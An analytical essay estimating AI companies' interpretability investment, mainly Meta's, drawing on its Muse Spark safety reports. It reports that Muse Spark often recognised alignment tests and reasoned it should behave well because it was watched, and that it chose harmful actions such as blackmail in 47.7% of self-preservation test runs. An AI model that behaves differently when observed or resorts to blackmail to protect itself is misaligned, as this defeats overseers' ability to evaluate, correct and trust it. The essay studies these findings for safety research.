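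Reputation, by contrast, gives a company a reason to mention its interpretability team, which makes silence more informative. According to Delaney and colleagues, a company known for developing AI safely will probably find it easier to attract talented staff and customers. But the gain is probably larger for Anthropic, which presents safety as its purpose, than for Meta, whose customers mostly came for social media. A comparison of published work will therefore tend to exaggerate Anthropic's lead over Meta.

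Some research stays unpublished simply because nobody wants to write the paper. This probably affects small teams most, since a team can lose a large part of its visible output when one person decides not to write something up.

### Meta's research groups

Meta has done some interpretability research. In 2024, its Fundamental AI Research (FAIR) group released the LM Transparency Tool, which traces the parts of a language model that contributed to a prediction. It is unclear how much of this work Meta does, or whether anyone there studies the internals of its main commercial models before release.

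The large paper counts don't reliably measure Meta's output. Delaney and colleagues left Meta out, though they acknowledged that it is a leading developer by some criteria. Strauss and colleagues included Meta but did not collect papers from its website, and they warned that their sample probably underestimates corporate research as a result. A low number for Meta in their data would therefore be weak evidence of low output.

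Meta has also reorganised so much that FAIR's older work is a poor guide to the company's current priorities. It formed Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025 to build its most advanced models. Meta says it spent nine months rebuilding its AI systems, changing model architecture, optimization and data curation (Fortune, 2026). The first result was Muse Spark, released in April 2026.

Muse Spark also gave outsiders less access than Meta's earlier Llama models, which were open, so anyone could record their activations. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that Muse Spark is proprietary, though Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the Muse family would also include open models. By September, Albergotti was describing a new family of open-source Meta models in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (2026). Meta's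 *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes the safety tests for another open release, a coding model.

Meta's open models help the field, but other people's research on them isn't an investment by Meta. For example, Anthropic trained natural language autoencoders for Llama 3.3 70B, and that work belongs in Anthropic's total. A search for interpretability papers about Llama would find a lot of research that Meta neither did nor paid for.

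At the end of June 2026, Meta hired specialists from Virtue AI, an AI safety start-up, including the co-founders Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo. It let the group go after about three months, according to 전 (2026), in *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고* ("Meta dismisses AI safety experts three months after hiring them"). In *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, Gold (2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying that the arrangement "didn't work out as planned". The company attributed the split to a clash of working styles and said that its superintelligence group was still focused on safety, alignment and risk management.

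There is no evidence that Meta hired the group to study model internals, so it would be wrong to record this as a cut in interpretability. But it shows that a headcount can be very misleading at a company with a small safety staff. A count in August would have included all three founders, who alone would have added 60% to the earlier estimate of five full-time equivalents (FTE) in Meta's superintelligence safety group. A count in December would have included none of them. If each worked full time for three months, they added 0.75 FTE over the year.

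### What the Muse reports contain

The best evidence on Meta comes from its safety reports, because one of them covers a problem that interpretability was an obvious tool for studying. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* says Apollo Research found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model Apollo had examined. Muse Spark often called scenarios "alignment tests", sometimes mentioned Apollo by name, and reasoned that it should behave well because it was being tested.

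Meta then had a language model read Muse Spark's written reasoning across its alignment tests. On average, the reasoning showed some suspicion of being tested in 10.9% of runs, with rates of 17.6% on publicly available tests and 1.0% on Meta's private ones. Muse Spark's training data may have included discussions of the public tests, or Meta's private tests may have been more realistic.

Meta then compared runs where the model mentioned a test with runs where it did not. The table shows five of these comparisons.

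| Test | Runs that mentioned a test | Measure | Test mentioned | Test not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declining questions that have no clear answer | 100 of 1,178 | Correct refusals to guess | 82% | 57% |
| Questions about missing images | 208 of 2,978 | Invented answers | 14% | 32% |
| Following the right instruction when several conflict | 621 of 9,131 | Score | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Deception | 321 of 898 | Deception score | 0.01 | 0.02 |
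| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | 3 of 1,319 | Sycophantic answers | 100% | 58% |

The first three differences were statistically significant, and in all three the model did better when it mentioned a test. Meta found only limited evidence that awareness changed the model's behaviour. It also cautioned that something else might explain both the awareness and the better scores, such as some prompts being both easier and more obviously tests.

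The analysis has two further weaknesses. The sycophancy test had almost no chance of detecting an effect because it had only three aware runs. More importantly, the runs in which Muse Spark did not mention a test probably include some in which it silently recognised one. That would make the two groups more alike and hide part of any real effect. Meta acknowledged that a model could recognise a test without saying so, and that its figures were a lower bound.

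Anthropic had published a way to deal with this problem seven months earlier, when it suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of test awareness and ran the tests again. Meta had full access to Muse Spark's activations and could have tried the same thing. Its discussion of evaluation awareness includes no such experiment and calls only for "more robust methods" in future work. (It could not have copied the natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used on Claude Opus 4.6, because Anthropic published those nine days after the date on Meta's report.)

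The next release gave Meta another reason to study its models' internals. In a test where an AI agent can protect itself or its goals only by doing harm, such as through blackmail, Muse Spark acted harmfully in 47.7% of runs. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), published ten weeks later, puts the figure at 1.1% for the new version. Meta had said it was working to reduce this behaviour, so the improvement may well be real. But a model that had learned to recognise this well-known public test could produce the same result.

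In a separate set of 437 adversarial scenarios, Muse Spark 1.1 almost never mentioned being tested. This is mildly reassuring, but it again relies on what the model writes, and Meta notes elsewhere in the report that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect its underlying computation. The two reports are each more than 100 pages long, and their tables of contents list many kinds of behavioural test but no section on interpretability or model internals.

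This silence is stronger evidence than a missing paper, because Meta had a serious problem, a published method for studying it and a long report in which to put the result. But Meta might have had a team whose tools weren't ready, or one in FAIR that had little connection to the people writing the report. Suppose there was a 40% chance of silence if Meta had a team able to study Muse Spark's internals, and that silence was certain if it didn't. Starting from 50%, the chance that Meta had such a team in April 2026 then falls to about 29%. If the chance of silence with a team was 20%, the result is 17%, and if it was 60%, the result is 38%. Meta probably had no such team, but this is far from certain.

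Meta's other safety reports don't lower the estimate much. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a version of the same model that can coordinate several agents, and it has the narrower aim of checking for catastrophic risks. A team that had nothing ready for the first report could easily have missed the second, so the second report's omission of interpretability adds little evidence.

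Lack of money is unlikely to explain why a company like Meta would have no interpretability team. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) reports that the company trained its October models at a gigawatt-scale data centre. A few researchers and the chips to run their experiments would cost very little by comparison. If Meta did little interpretability research in 2026, it either chose other work or could not recruit the people.

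### xAI

The evidence on xAI is thinner and older. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (August 2025) describes an approach to safety evaluation that "focuses on measuring specific safety-relevant behaviors". The *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (September 2025) reuses the earlier card's test of whether the model refuses to help with serious crimes.

These statements are better evidence than silence because they describe what xAI did, and they indicate that it relied mainly on testing behaviour. But both cards came out before Claude Sonnet 4.5's, when even companies with large interpretability teams normally relied on behavioural tests, so the statements are very weak evidence about whether xAI had a team. A Grok card from late 2026 would be a much better test.

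Job advertisements might provide more evidence, because xAI is fairly open about its hiring. In March 2026, Denain and Hutcheson found 27 openings there for people to produce and label training data, work that other developers tend to outsource or keep less visible. If xAI were recruiting several interpretability researchers, it would probably advertise for them too. Checking this would require searching xAI's advertisements for interpretability roles, and doing the same for Anthropic as a comparison. The search would still miss a team that was already fully staffed.

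Axios reported in September 2026 that every frontier lab had a team studying its own AI. Taken literally, that would include both xAI and Meta. Sweeping claims are often slightly wrong, and these two companies would be the most likely exceptions, but the report is still a reason not to enter zero for either of them.

### Microsoft and Chinese developers

Microsoft is mostly an example of how counting methods can leave a company out of the data. Delaney and colleagues left it out, and Strauss and colleagues did not collect papers from its website, so its investment is unmeasured and not necessarily low. Microsoft maintains InterpretML, an open-source toolkit for explaining machine-learning models, but the toolkit is mainly used with much simpler models than the ones behind chatbots and would add little even to a broad count.

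Chinese developers have the same problem, since neither count includes any of them. Anyone judging Alibaba by released dictionaries would have given it zero until April 2026, when it published a set covering seven models. Its researchers must have started well before then, so the zero was already wrong before the release.

DeepSeek has had no comparable release, but that is weak evidence that it does no interpretability research. DeepSeek makes its models' weights available, so outside researchers can study them whether or not the company does, and its own researchers may publish under university affiliations or in Chinese. Until someone searches for that work, the estimate for DeepSeek should stay close to the initial one. Alibaba's example is a small reason to raise that initial estimate, because it shows that a Chinese developer can find interpretability useful for fixing its products.

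### What companies have to disclose

Asking companies directly would help, because a refusal to answer is more informative than a failure to publish. A company may never have thought to publish the size of its interpretability team. But if it declines to give the number on a survey that its rivals have completed, the most likely explanations are that it has a general policy of secrecy or that the number is embarrassing. Its answers to the other questions would help show which.

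Existing scorecards show how such a survey could work. The *Meta Transparency Report*, from Stanford CRFM, a university centre that studies large AI models, scores Meta's disclosures question by question. For example, it gives Meta credit for describing how it acquires training data. A question about how many full-time-equivalent staff work on interpretability, with the definition attached, would fit this format well.

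The main disclosure laws focus on risks and incidents. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. A developer can fulfil those duties without giving a headcount or budget for any field of research. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to provide enough staff, money and computing power to manage severe risks, but this commitment does not require them to publish the amounts.

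Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, revised in April 2026, makes a similar promise. The director responsible for risk is to have staff, money and computing power "sufficient to perform state-of-the-art risk mitigation and assessment". As with Anthropic's "significant investment" in 2024, outsiders can't check the amount or compare it with the previous year's. The framework's list of research priorities covers better evaluations, stronger safeguards and monitoring after release, but does not mention interpretability. The word appears elsewhere in the framework, but only in reference to training that makes a model's written reasoning harder to follow, which a keyword search would wrongly count as a mention of the field.

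The framework also commits Meta to describing the "time and resources spent" on its evaluations, which is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring a figure for effort. The commitment covers the testing of a particular model, not longer-term interpretability research. But if Meta examined a model's internals in a pre-release test, outsiders could cite the commitment to ask how much work that took.
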